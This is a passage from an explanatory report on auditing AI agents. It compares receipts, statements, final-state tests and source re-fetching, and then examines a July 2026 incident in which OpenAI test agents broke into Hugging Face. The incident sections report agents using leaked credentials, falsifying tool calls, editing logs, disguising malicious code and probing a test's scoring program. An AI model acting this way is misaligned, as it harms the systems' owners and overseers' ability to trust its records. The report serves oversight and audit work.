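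A statement may not show who sent each refund. If the agent and the shop's staff use the same key, an employee could have sent the second refund. Giving the agent its own key would usually make the sender clear. Statements also tend to list only completed payments, whereas a Sello receipt can show that the agent made a request that the service refused.

### Evidence that does not last or transfer

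The shop can trust what it reads over its own secure connection, but it may be unable to prove to anyone else what it saw, because it could have changed a saved page, like any other saved TLS session. This matters less if the payment service still has its records and is willing to give them to a court or an insurer in a dispute. A signed receipt or a notarised session lets the shop support its claim without the service's help.

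Records can also change after a session. The order system may replace "refund pending" with "refunded", and a customer may delete the agent's email. An auditor who looks a month later sees the latest state, which may not show what the agent did. If the shop's staff recovered the extra 40 euros before the audit, the account balance would be correct and only the list of transactions would show the error. The auditor should read histories where they exist and save a dated copy of the records soon after each session.

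The choice between receipts and direct checks depends on who has to believe the result. If the shop only wants to know whether its agent paid twice, the statement is simpler and more complete than receipts. If the shop expects to argue with the operator in court over a record that the service may later delete, it also needs signed evidence.

### Final-state tests

Researchers score agents with a kind of direct check, comparing the final state of a database with the correct one. Advani found the false claim of a $686 airline refund this way.

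These tests are easier to run on a benchmark than in a working shop, because the benchmark's designers know in advance what the database should contain. The shop has to work out the correct state from its rules. This is fairly simple for refunds, since each order can have at most one refund, for no more than the price paid. But if the agent could reasonably resolve a complaint in several ways, there may be no single correct state to compare with.

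A final-state test also misses actions that leave the final state unchanged. If an agent refunded the wrong customer and then reversed the payment, the final balance would look correct. Reading a confidential file changes nothing in the database. The auditor can catch some of these actions by comparing the list of transactions as well as the final values, but only if the service records them.

### Re-fetching pages and repeating calculations

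An agent that reports information instead of changing a system leaves no final state to inspect, but an auditor can check the sources it cites. Basu proposes this for agents that carry out long web tasks on their own, where NabaOS doesn't control the individual tool calls and so can't issue receipts for them. The checker fetches every URL the agent cites and flags a citation if the page doesn't exist or its content differs from the agent's claim.

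Basu reports that re-fetching caught 78.4% of the 200 invented sources in the test. It missed the rest partly because some websites limit requests or block visitors from certain countries, and because pages change after the agent reads them. The same problems can make an honest citation look false, so an auditor should retry a failed fetch rather than accuse the agent of inventing the source.

Re-fetching can also miss the error the benchmark counts, which is citing a source the agent never opened. An agent might remember a real page from its training and cite it correctly without opening it. The checker would then fetch the page, find the right content and pass the citation. That is enough for a user who only wants to know whether the information is correct, but an auditor who has to establish that the agent checked the current version needs a record of the agent's own request.

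Basu suggests similar checks, such as repeating calculations, testing whether dates are plausible and comparing important facts with a second source. In his example, an agent reports a closing share price of $150 and an independent service gives $148.50. The discrepancy is worth investigating, but either source could be wrong. Checks that use the network add 200 to 500 milliseconds, compared with about 12 for checking receipts. The delay would annoy someone in a conversation but hardly matters for an audit that runs afterwards.

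### How financial auditors ask outside parties

Financial auditors have long faced the same problem, because a company's books may leave out a debt or list money that doesn't exist. So they write to the company's banks and customers to ask what their records show, a procedure called external confirmation. The auditor sends the request and receives the reply directly, so the company can't change either.

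In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) covers this procedure for public company audits in its standard AS 2310. For cash held by third parties and money owed by customers, the standard requires the auditor to obtain confirmations or directly access information maintained by a knowledgeable outside source. If neither is feasible for customers' debts, the auditor has to look for outside evidence indirectly. The international standard, ISA 505, sets rules for confirmations but leaves the auditor to judge when to use them.

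When a customer doesn't reply, both standards require the auditor to follow up and then look for other evidence, such as a later payment or a shipping document. Under ISA 505, if only a reply would be sufficient evidence and none arrives, the auditor must consider how this affects the audit opinion. Both standards also discourage relying on requests that ask for an answer only if the other party disagrees, because no answer could mean agreement or an unopened letter. The shop's auditor should likewise respond to a missing receipt by checking the payment statement. If the statement is unavailable too, the correct result is "undecidable".

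### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's records showed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company detected the intrusion itself. According to SecurityBrief UK, Hugging Face's monitoring software used language models to sort through security data and detected the compromise by combining several signals.

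These records showed what had happened but not who had done it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face said at first that it didn't know which model had powered the agents. The agents had also used Hugging Face users' login credentials that had been exposed online. If Hugging Face had issued receipts tied to those credentials, the users would have received them, not OpenAI. An owner that searches only for its own agent's token would miss actions like these.

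The two companies made the connection by comparing records, since each held details that the other could check. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

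Hugging Face then reconstructed the attack in detail. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company as listing about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover" from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. The service's own monitoring exposed the intrusion, but much of the detail came from these logs, which the attackers had left behind. The total is a minimum because it includes only the actions recovered. Axios reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions, but that is too vague to show how many are missing.

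Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' side of the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI supplied all the transcripts and messages they analysed. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they could question its researchers and request more data but couldn't search its systems themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

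### Testing whether the logs were complete

Wijk and colleagues used the agents' message board to check whether the transcripts were complete. The agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this board, which OpenAI had not intended them to have. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. If they had a transcript for every agent on the board, they should have found an author for every message.

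The first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, did badly on the test. Of the 15 sampled messages related to the attack, the investigators could trace only three to an author, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Every transcript could have been genuine, like the ten receipts in Figuera's example, and most of the record would still have been missing.

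OpenAI later supplied a broader set of transcripts, found with a simple search for mentions of the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93, identified the likely author of six more and could not place one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Because some transcripts had gaps or ended early, they estimated that they could read a bit over 90% of the activity.

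This is a good method, and an auditor could use it on a much smaller scale by sampling lines from a payment statement and looking for each one in the agent's trace. But the sample was small, and with one failure in 100, the true share of messages without an author in the set could still be almost 5%. The test also compared two sets of records from OpenAI. An agent that never used the board would not have appeared in either, and the test did not compare the transcripts with the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered.

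A nearly complete set of transcripts can still contain false entries. On their third visit, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, showing a command or result that differed from the real one. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. The agents had also edited log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts because a separate mechanism had recorded them.

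The investigators used audit agents because nobody could read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and spent roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was auditing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but acknowledge that they had to accept much of the model's analysis and might not have noticed if it had lied.

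The transcripts showed the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face's records could not. In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to their test. After reading the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Many had already worked out the answers, but wrongly believed that the program would also check how they got them.
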